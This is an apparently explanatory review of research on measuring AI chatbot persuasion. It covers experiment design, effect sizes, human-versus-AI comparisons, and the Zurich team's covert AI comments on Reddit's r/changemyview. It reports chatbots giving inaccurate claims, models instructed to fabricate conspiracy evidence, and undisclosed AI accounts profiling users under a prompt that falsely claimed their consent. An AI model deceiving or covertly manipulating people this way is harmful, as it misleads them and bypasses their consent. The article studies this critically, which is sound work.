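# Measuring AI persuasion in the real world under ethical limits on field experiments

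## What counts as persuasion, and why the setting matters

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. Most recent research on it concerns chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text of their own. A chatbot can argue for a policy or candidate, answer objections as they come up, and do this with a great many people at once.

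Researchers usually measure AI persuasion by paying volunteers to talk to a chatbot and asking for their views afterward, and often beforehand. Chatbots do change minds in these studies. It is harder to measure how much they change the minds of people who never signed up. The most direct test would be to secretly try to persuade strangers, but rules on consent and deception restrict such experiments. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one anyway, on the discussion site Reddit in 2024–2025. Others have looked for ways to measure the same effect with people's permission.

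Persuasion here means a change that a message causes in someone's attitude, belief or behavior. For example, a resident who reads a leaflet about her city's planned tram line may come to think the line will cost less than she assumed (a belief), warm to the project (an attitude) or vote for it (a behavior), and any of these can change without the others. Most chatbot studies focus on attitudes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, defines attitude change as a shift in a person's feelings or stance toward an issue, person or policy after exposure to the model's message.

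People may rate a message as convincing even if it changes no one's mind. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that such ratings rarely track measured effects. They criticize OpenAI for relying mainly on ratings when it assessed the political persuasiveness of its o1 model.

Manipulation is a narrower and more disputed idea than persuasion. Roughly, a message manipulates when it works by getting around a person's judgment, for example through a lie or a hidden motive, whereas an honest argument gives the person something to judge. Nobody can tell the two apart from an opinion scale alone, because a resident who moves ten points toward supporting the tram after reading invented cost figures looks the same in the data as one who moves that far after reading true ones.

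### Random assignment and the size of an effect

To show that a message caused a change, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group gets the message, and the other gets nothing or a message about something unrelated. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any later difference too large for chance must come from the message. Asking the same people before and after makes the estimate more precise, but a before-and-after change without a comparison group is much weaker evidence, because people may shift in response to the week's news or because answering a question twice made them think.

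In a survey experiment, researchers recruit consenting people, randomly assign them to a message or conversation, and ask their views afterward, and often beforehand too. A field experiment also randomizes, but it takes place where people ordinarily act, such as a forum, an app in daily use or an election campaign.

Studies report effects in several units that are easy to confuse. Suppose residents rate their support for the tram from 0 to 100, and those who read the leaflet average 60 while the comparison group averages 50. The effect is 10 points. Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, so to compare results, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. If answers about the tram have an SD of 30, then 10 points is a third of an SD. Studies also report changes in the share of people who support something, in percentage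 points. If support rises from 50% of residents to 53%, the effect is 3 percentage points. A shift on the scale does not translate directly into a change in that share, since a resident who goes from 20 to 30 probably still votes no.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give one result in three forms. A single openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they divided the answers to one of their questions into support and everything else, the change was 21 percentage points, which sounds far bigger than the other two figures.

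### From one conversation to a population

A persuasive conversation that nobody has persuades nobody. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps: a person must first receive a message, and only then can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues apply this to chatbots and object that almost all earlier research had studied only the second step. For a chatbot, receiving has two parts of its own, because a person has to come across the thing and then actually talk to it. That gives a simple formula:

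**effect on a population = share reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage**

Exposure is the share of people whom a persuasive message reaches. Uptake is the share of people offered a conversation with a chatbot who take part in it.

Suppose supporters of the tram send 100,000 voters a text message with a link to a chatbot that argues for it. One voter in five opens the message, and one in twenty of those 20,000 starts a conversation, which leaves 1,000 people. The chatbot is effective and raises their support by 10 points on average. Across all 100,000 voters, average support rises by 0.20 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1 points. Doubling the chatbot's effect to a remarkable 20 points would increase that to 0.2, and so would getting two voters in five to open the message.

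The formula leaves out anyone who hears the arguments second-hand from a friend. Its last term also has to be the effect on people who would actually click the link, and they may differ from paid volunteers.

Now suppose the campaign picked those 100,000 voters at random from a list of 200,000 and sent the rest nothing. Afterward, it polls both halves and subtracts the average for the untexted half from the average for the texted half. The result is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference between everyone assigned to a treatment and everyone assigned to the comparison, whether or not the treatment reached them. Here it is 0.1 points. The complier effect is the average effect on people who received the treatment because of their assignment. To get it, the campaign divides the 0.1 points by the share who talked to the chatbot because of the text message. That share is 1%,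 so the result is the 10 points again. This works only if the text message changes no minds by itself. If some people in the untexted half find the chatbot on their own, the campaign must subtract their share from the 1% before dividing.

Both numbers are right, but for different purposes. An election regulator who wants to know whether the campaign shifted views across the city needs the 0.1, while someone who wants to know how the chatbot affects its users needs the 10. The 10 is much harder to estimate precisely. With an SD of 30 and all 200,000 people polled, the 0.1 has a margin of error of about ±0.26 points. Dividing by 0.01 gives the 10 a margin of about ±26 points, so even a study this large could not rule out that the conversation has no effect.

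A good practical reason to pay volunteers is that nearly everyone assigned to the chatbot then uses it. The intent-to-treat and complier effects are therefore almost the same, and a study needs only a few thousand people.

### How a setting inflates or shrinks an effect

Paying people to talk keeps exposure and uptake close to 100%, but it also changes other conditions. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) collects older criticisms of survey experiments. Nearly everyone in an experiment receives the message, while people outside it are busy with their own lives and give messages little attention. Experiments also lack the rival messages that would weaken the effect of any one message. Researchers tend to ask their questions within minutes, before any effect has had time to fade.

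Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly, a problem known as experimenter demand. Field experiments can have this problem too. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which all participants knew that the researchers might ask them to follow particular creators. The researchers therefore checked stated opinions against evidence that participants would find harder to change to please them, including YouTube viewing histories, donation choices and validated voter turnout. They also found a leftward shift in policy views among participants who did not see their assigned creators' content as political and so would have had trouble guessing the study's aim.

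Survey experiments might also understate how persuasive a chatbot can be, for two reasons that Velez and colleagues give. First, participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas the assistant on someone's phone may remember earlier conversations, and its user may already trust it to some degree. Second, participants have only one conversation, while a real assistant could return to a subject for weeks. Only a study that varies familiarity and repetition can show how large any such bias is.

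Observing people in daily life avoids these problems but introduces self-selection. People mostly take in information that already interests them, and that interest may affect how much they change their minds. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccine information, addresses this by first asking participants what they would like to read. Some then receive their choice, while others randomly receive information they did not pick. The second group makes it possible to measure how people respond to information they would otherwise have skipped.

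### Experiments and real audiences compared

In 1959, long before chatbots, the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland, who made important contributions to the study of attitude change (Shepard, *Carl Iver Hovland*), tried to explain a contradiction between experiments and surveys. Experiments on communication kept finding sizable changes of opinion, but surveys that asked people what they had seen or heard, and what they thought, found that few had changed their opinions at all.

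On Hovland's account, neither set of findings was wrong, because experimenters and survey researchers had studied different situations. An experimenter gives the message to everyone in the room, including people who would never have sought it out. Outside experiments, people choose which messages to follow, so the audience consists largely of people who already agree, and there is little opinion left to change. Experimenters also tended to choose issues on which opinion moves easily, while the surveys often dealt with matters such as voting, which people had decided long before.

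Hovland was comparing studies that differed in topic, date and audience, whereas Barabas and Jerit matched all three. In March 2007 they had survey participants read a short text stating that the reserves of Medicare, the US health program for older people, would run out in 2018, and those of Social Security, the public pension, in 2040. The following month the programs' trustees announced nearly the same facts, and the press covered it. The announcement and its coverage created a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that exposes some people and not others. Barabas and Jerit did the same in 2008 with a new test for immigrants seeking citizenship.

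In one of the two Medicare surveys, 61% of those who had read the text knew which program would run short first, compared with 47% of those who had not. The real announcement did not visibly change knowledge in the comparison group as a whole, where 47% answered correctly before it and 45% after. People who had probably seen the news did learn something, but only about 30% of people in that survey used a news source that carried the facts. Across three comparisons, knowledge rose by an average of 17 percentage points in the survey experiments and 11 among the people most likely to have seen the news. Beliefs, such as whether Medicare was in crisis, moved by 7 points in the experiments and 1 point among that same group of people.

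So exposure explains a good part of the gap in knowledge, but apparently not the gap in beliefs. Barabas and Jerit suspect that survey participants absorb a text more thoroughly than people who come across it in the news, and that competing messages weaken the effect of real coverage even on people who see it. For the second point, they cite the Medicare survey, in which knowledge rose by 22 points in the experiment but by 9 among people counted as exposed to the real coverage. This comparison is weaker than they suggest because the survey didn't ask about news sources. They counted college graduates as the exposed group, so some of the shortfall may come from graduates who never saw the story.

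The samples were also small, so each natural comparison had only a 38% to 54% chance of detecting a belief change as large as the one in the matching experiment. But Barabas and Jerit put the chance of missing such a change in all three comparisons at 17%.

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomized the setting. They assigned half of 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, to a laboratory study and half to a field experiment. In the laboratory, the treatment group read four stories from the local newspaper on a screen and then answered questions. In the field, the treatment group got the newspaper free every Sunday for a month, and a questionnaire came by mail after the second issue.

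Six of the 17 questions showed a statistically significant effect in the laboratory but not in the field, and one showed the reverse. On average, the laboratory effects were about 3 percentage points larger, and the gap was widest on the questions most obviously related to the stories. For example, all four stories covered the governor, Rick Scott, negatively. In the laboratory, 23% of those who read them approved of him, compared with 32% of those who did not. In the field, the figures were 27% and 26%.

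Some of that gap may be due to the stories' effects fading before field participants answered. Among those who mailed the questionnaire back early, three of the four significant differences between laboratory and field disappeared. Some of the gap may also have arisen because some households didn't read the four stories, and nobody knows how many did. Only 7% of those invited came to the laboratory, and 19% returned the mailed questionnaire.

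The two halves of the study also differed in consent. Laboratory participants made an appointment, came to a campus and gave their consent. The households got a flyer saying they had won a subscription in a drawing, partly so that they would not connect the newspaper with the questionnaire. Jerit and colleagues describe this as the normal pattern, with informed consent common in the laboratory but not in the field. The pattern seems hard to avoid, because people who know they are being studied read more carefully and may start guessing at the purpose. The most natural setting is therefore one where people have not agreed to be studied. Few would mind this with a free Sunday newspaper, but a study of a chatbot that tries to change strangers' politics would have to keep them equally unaware to be as realistic.

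## Experiments with paid volunteers who talk to a chatbot

Most researchers who study chatbot persuasion give up the realism of field experiments and recruit paid volunteers who consent. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Other teams follow much the same procedure.

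### One experiment from start to finish

A participant finds the study on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. She passes a short writing test, reads a consent form explaining that she may talk to an AI model, and gives some basic facts about herself. The software then picks a political issue at random. She rates her agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explains her view in her own words.

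Researchers then randomly assign participants to groups. The comparison group has no persuasive conversation. Others talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. Researchers also randomize which model these participants talk to, which of eight persuasion strategies it follows and whether it receives any information about them. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by a model.

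The participant and the chatbot talk for two to ten turns, each consisting of one message from each side. She can leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. She then rates the same statements again and answers questions about the conversation. Finally, the researchers debrief her by explaining what they did and why, and correcting anything false they told her.

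Hackenburg and colleagues calculate the effect by subtracting the comparison group's average second rating from the chatbot group's. Between 2% and 4% of participants quit after assignment, with slightly higher rates in some conditions than in others, which could bias the comparison. The main results held when the researchers assumed that nobody who quit had changed their mind. A month after the first of their three experiments, they asked people who had taken part in it for their views again.

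### How far opinions move

Conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the chatbot's position, or 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with it. There were more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, and some participants had more than one.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a static message written by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3.6 points more. Earlier in 2025, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Their study was smaller, and a small study can easily miss a gap of three or four points.

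A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Opinions about presidential candidates moved much less. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people each exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, and support for the favored candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100. People who opposed that candidate moved further than supporters. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points toward Harris after about six minutes with the chatbot that favored her. Roughly a third of the overall effect remained a month later.

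Lin and colleagues found a much larger shift, of at least 10 points, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. This fits Hovland's point about the choice of issues. Most voters had made up their minds about Trump long before 2024, but few had probably thought as much about psychedelics. The team later ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai note that, across the countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts.

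Vargiu and Nai compare the American result with political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because the chatbot figure measures movement along a scale and the advertising figure measures a share of votes. One referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* asked how many people had actually crossed the scale's midpoint, since moving from 100 to 98 is an easy concession.

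### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors its arguments to each person, a common worry. They gave some models the participant's first rating and written explanation, and gave others details such as age and party as well. Personalization added just 0.4 points on average, and never more than one point under any method.

Further training mattered more. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of freely downloadable models, but only 0.6 to that of leading commercial ones. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o made a larger difference. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although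 the two were thought to be the same size.

Of the eight strategies, giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective. Models with that instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques well regarded by persuasion researchers, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

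Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, which they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. However, they randomized the model's instructions rather than the number of claims directly, and telling a model to use facts probably changes its tone and message length too. Information density is the best explanation so far of why some chatbots persuade more than others, but this experiment could not isolate its effect.

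The chatbots' claims were less accurate in the most persuasive conditions. Overall, an automated check against web sources rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and strategy, which moved opinion by 15.9 points, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

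The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence across all conditions, where the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after they controlled for the total number of claims. A model that produces 25 claims in nine minutes seems to run short of true ones, and the participant has no time to check them.

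### Chatbots against people

Studies up to May 2025 found that language models persuaded people about as well as humans did, a comparison that matters to campaigns that can already hire canvassers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, which is indistinguishable from zero.

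The results behind that average vary widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model used, the format (a conversation or a single message) and the topic could explain the variation. None did so by itself, but the three together accounted for 82% of it. With only 12 estimates, a figure that high could easily arise by chance. The three factors also overlap heavily. Every estimate for a GPT-3 model came from a single written message, every estimate for a Claude model came from a conversation, and all the health topics used single messages. If Claude had done better than GPT-3, the cause could have been either the newer model or the conversation. One of the seven studies also measured how effective people thought a message was, which Chen and colleagues warn is a poor guide to whether it changes minds.

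Newer models have since out-persuaded people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The 18,978 conversations involved 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders, and many took part several times on different issues. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

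The human persuaders were skilled or experienced. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. A third group had performed best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 online workers.

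| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practice against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward they made more claims and wrote longer messages, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

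Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed worked much better. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed the limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of about ±1.7. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

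This is stronger evidence for the role of information than the 2025 study, because the researchers restricted the AI's output and the effect shrank. Still, they changed length and speed together, and participants also found the slower AI more human. The setup also put the human experts at some disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply, whereas a real campaigner would have a file of prepared answers. The AI's advantage over experts in these conversations comes mostly from how much it can write, and better software for the experts might reduce it.

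In September 2026, the researchers contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

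The studies described so far measured what people told researchers they thought. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what 14,779 people in the UK did. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on an issue such as child poverty or facial recognition. To count as having signed, they had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

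People whose chatbot argued for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who chatted about a neutral topic. The gap was 19.7 points in a second experiment with newer models and different strategies. The conversations also raised donations to the organization, by an average of 8 pence in the first experiment.

Chatbots can therefore change behavior, at least when the action is easy and immediate. But the strategies that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for raising support for the petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction to mix techniques freely. Effects on opinion and effects on signing were uncorrelated across the 15 conditions of the first experiment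 and the eight strategies of the second.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may generalize poorly to behavior. Their correlations only weakly support so broad a claim, because they were calculated across 15 conditions and then eight, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which would make a correlation hard to detect. And a correlation across conditions does not show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. An exploratory analysis is more informative. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. On this reading, the chatbot won over some doubters and also got sympathizers to act on views they already held. An opinion scale would mostly miss the second effect.

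The donation test in the debater study had a similar result. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. For this test, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

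### What a paid conversation leaves out

These experiments establish quite firmly that when people complete a text conversation with a persuasive chatbot, their stated opinions move toward its position. Different teams found this with many models and on hundreds of issues, and random assignment rules out most other explanations.

Experimenter demand is harder to rule out. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would not still hold the new opinion months later. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but the other 11 could have faded because people forgot the arguments or because some of the shift was politeness to begin with. The follow-up cannot separate the two. The signatures and donations are reassuring because both required something of participants, but signing takes little effort and participants had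 been given the £1 they could donate.

These experiments measure only the last term in the formula for a population's response, the effect on those who engage. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how far people would "voluntarily sustain cognitively demanding political discussions" with AI outside a survey, and they suspect that the conditions that make a chatbot most persuasive are the hardest to reproduce. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues write of "captive attention" and suggest that getting people to engage may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique. Estimating how many voters would start such a conversation requires a different kind of study.

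The last term is uncertain for the general public because it was measured on people who sign up for surveys. A referee for the study of the 2024 election argued that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than most voters. Participants in the debater study's political experiments averaged about four conversations each, which makes them unusually practiced listeners. The AI's advantage also held in their first session, but Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would never opt in may react differently.

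None of these studies measured whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject add up, or whether a tenth conversation has any effect. Participants also did not hear from the opposing side before they gave their second rating. If both campaigns in an election used equally good chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out.

### Consent and correction

The study that came closest to including a rival message did so for ethical reasons. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots can spread false beliefs as effectively as they correct them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

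In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 among people whose chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 among those whose chatbot argued against it. Everyone had a persuasive conversation, so each figure is a before-and-after change, but people were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the gap of about 26 points measures the effect of which side the chatbot argued. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did nearly as well at both tasks. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Three of four newer models promoted conspiracies effectively. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

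Volunteers were paid to have a conversation that would leave many of them misinformed. The consent form disclosed that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. This comes close to authorized deception, in which participants agree beforehand that the researchers will withhold or misstate some facts about the study.

In the debriefing, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy first read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to rebut every false claim in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during the debriefing and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below that level.

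The correction is impressive as a safeguard, but it overstates what a rival message would do in an election, because no campaign gets to speak immediately after its opponent, with the opponent's transcript and a notice that the opponent was lying. Participants gave their final rating within minutes, so the result does not show whether the correction outlasts the false belief. The final rating also covered only the theory under discussion, although in the first experiment, hearing the case for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that nobody had mentioned.

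Other studies in this group withheld less information from participants, or different information. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the debater study, they consented to a conversation without learning whether their partner was human. In the petition study, the models were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade participants, who learned this in the debriefing.

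A debriefing cannot undo every effect. By the petition study's estimates, its conversations produced about 2,400 more signatures on real petitions than neutral conversations would have, and the organizations received them before anyone was debriefed. Costello and colleagues were more cautious about people outside their study. They wanted to know whether participants would spread the conspiracy theories online, but inducing them to do so would have exposed people who had not consented and could not be debriefed. Instead, they had participants write mock posts and say how likely they would be to share them. Arguments against a conspiracy theory changed those posts a great deal, while arguments for one had very little effect.

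## The University of Zurich's secret experiment on r/changemyview: design and results

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, from accounts that passed for ordinary users, and counted how often a comment changed someone's mind. The people they tried to persuade had not agreed to take part, and the forum's moderators heard about the experiment only after it was over.

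The researchers stayed anonymous, and after an outcry they decided not to publish. The main record is an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote while the experiment was still running. A copy is still available through Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

### A forum for people who want an argument

The Reddit forum r/changemyview had almost four million members at the time of the experiment. A user posts an opinion and the reasons for it, and other users argue against it. The poster must start answering within three hours, and every direct reply to the post must challenge or question some part of the view.

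When a comment changes a user's view, the user awards it a delta, the mathematical symbol for change, and explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot records the deltas and ranks users by how many they have earned. Original posters award most of the deltas that researchers study, but any user should award one to a comment that changed their view, according to forum guidance quoted in The Next Web's *Reddit's r/changemyview is a template for how all online discussion should be* (2019).

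Deltas appeal to researchers because they show which argument changed a person's mind, according to that person. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) used them to study more than 18,000 discussions from the forum's first years. Even on this forum, the poster gave no delta in about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers.

The Zurich team chose the forum partly because its users ask for arguments against their own views, which the team called "an ethical scenario". It also wanted to avoid using paid participants who know they are being watched. As Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers argued that studies with consent cannot show how people behave when they don't suspect an attempt to persuade them. The team ran the experiment even though the forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

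### From a new post to an AI comment

In the extended abstract's example, a user argues that schools should pay teachers more for teaching subjects that are hard to staff. When a post like this appeared, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet first judged whether someone could answer it without knowing about events after 2023. The team skipped posts that required such knowledge because the training data of at least one of its models ended in December 2023.

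Software then randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across conditions.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, and the models that wrote the comment also received these guesses. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for this profiling step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In the community-aligned condition, the comments came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.

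In each condition, the software generated 16 draft comments. The generic and personalized drafts came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Another model then chose the winner in a knockout tournament, comparing two drafts at a time. An account posted the winning draft after a random delay, usually around 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

A member of the team reviewed every comment for harmful content. The study plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed this review to happen "before or shortly after" the comment went up. If the reviewer found a comment ethically problematic, or if the comment mentioned that an AI had written it, the team would delete it and drop the post from the study.

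The experiment therefore tested a whole system. Few people write 16 replies to a stranger and publish the best one, but a well-equipped propagandist could, so the design suits the threat the team had in mind. It is less informative about what a chatbot would write if asked once. In a post reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators objected that using several models made the findings hard to interpret. The objection is fair, since nobody can tell which model did well, but it doesn't cast doubt on the number of deltas.

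The AI accounts also rarely commented more than once in a discussion. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions in the archive of AI comments that the moderators later released. These comments more closely resemble the static messages used in experiments with paid volunteers than the conversations.

Ho reports that the team started with 34 accounts and that 21 of them were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning nobody else could see what they wrote. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day, on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day.

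The researchers nevertheless took the experiment as a sign that AI accounts could blend into online communities, because no forum user raised the concern that AI had written the accounts' comments. This is weak evidence, since Reddit's systems had caught most of the accounts and users had a reason to keep quiet. The forum's Rule 3 normally restricts such accusations, and when the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the rule didn't prevent people from discussing the fake accounts there.

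### What the team reported

The team's main measure was the share of comments that earned a delta, which it compared with the same share for people's direct replies. It also ranked each condition against individual users who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. "Experts" are the users in that group who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Rank among users (percentile) | Rank among experts (percentile) |
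|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The researchers concluded that their comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and that the personalized condition was close to thresholds that "experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". The rate of deltas on one debating forum cannot support the second claim.

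The comparisons between the AI conditions are the most trustworthy because they are the only ones the team randomized. Personalization added 1.2 percentage points to the generic rate, but the margin of roughly ±8 points is too wide to distinguish a useful gain from none. This is consistent with the survey experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalization added very little. The abstract doesn't report how often the model guessed a poster's traits correctly, and an argument based on wrong guesses may be less persuasive than a generic one.

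The community-aligned comments earned about half as many deltas as the others. The gap between them and the generic comments is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. This result is surprising because the model that wrote them had been trained on successful human arguments. Perhaps the training reduced its success by making it argue more like people, but this condition also used only GPT-4o, while the others used three models, so the training may not be the cause.

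### The comparison with people

The most publicized claim, that AI was several times as persuasive as people, does not come from a randomized comparison. Every post in the experiment received an AI comment, and only the type of AI comment was randomized. The human figure comes from comments people wrote on posts they chose, at times they chose. The gap between 18% for AI and 2.7% for people may therefore reflect the choice of posts and the timing of comments, as well as who wrote them.

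One difference is that the AI usually replied within minutes, and early replies do better. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. This was also true of first-time commenters, so skilled users replying sooner doesn't fully explain it. The Zurich researchers report that their results held up when they controlled for the time between a post and a comment.

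A less obvious difference is that the human average gives more weight to posts with more replies. Suppose one post attracts 10 replies and another attracts 90, and each poster gives one delta. The human rate is then 2 deltas in 100 replies, or 2%. Now suppose an account replies once to each post, and its replies are exactly as good as everyone else's. Its chance of earning a delta is 1 in 10 on the first post and 1 in 90 on the second, which averages 5.6%. The account would look almost three times as persuasive as the other commenters even though its replies are no better.

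The numbers in that example are invented, but the pattern is real. Tan and colleagues found that a poster is more likely to change their view when more people argue with them, but that the likelihood grows more slowly than the number of challengers. Each reply to a busy post is therefore less likely to change the poster's view. The AI accounts spread their comments evenly over posts, while human comments cluster on the busy ones. This gives the AI accounts an advantage that controlling for time would only partly remove.

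The team also skipped posts about recent events, and the abstract does not indicate that the human figure excludes them. The comparison favors people in one respect, because a human comment counted as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it.

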